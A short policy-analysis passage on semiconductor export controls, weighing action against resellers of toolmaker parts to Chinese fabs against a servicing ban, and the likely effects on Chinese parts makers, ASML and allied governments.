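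Toolmakers have a commercial reason to support action against resellers. Allied governments would probably accept such action more readily than a servicing ban, as long as they prosecute dealers under their own laws. If the United States penalized a Dutch dealer for a sale that was legal in the Netherlands, it would revive the argument over applying American rules abroad.

Policing resale would help Chinese parts makers most at the advanced fabs that American toolmakers left in 2022. Resold original parts are among the few alternatives to Chinese copies there, so some fabs would buy the copies if investigators cut off that supply. The effect would be smaller for scanners, because ASML could still supply the parts that its licences allow.

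Ending servicing would also make resale harder to police. Fabs that now order parts from ASML or Tokyo Electron would have to look for them elsewhere, which would raise prices and attract more dealers. The toolmakers would be less able to tell which parts had moved.
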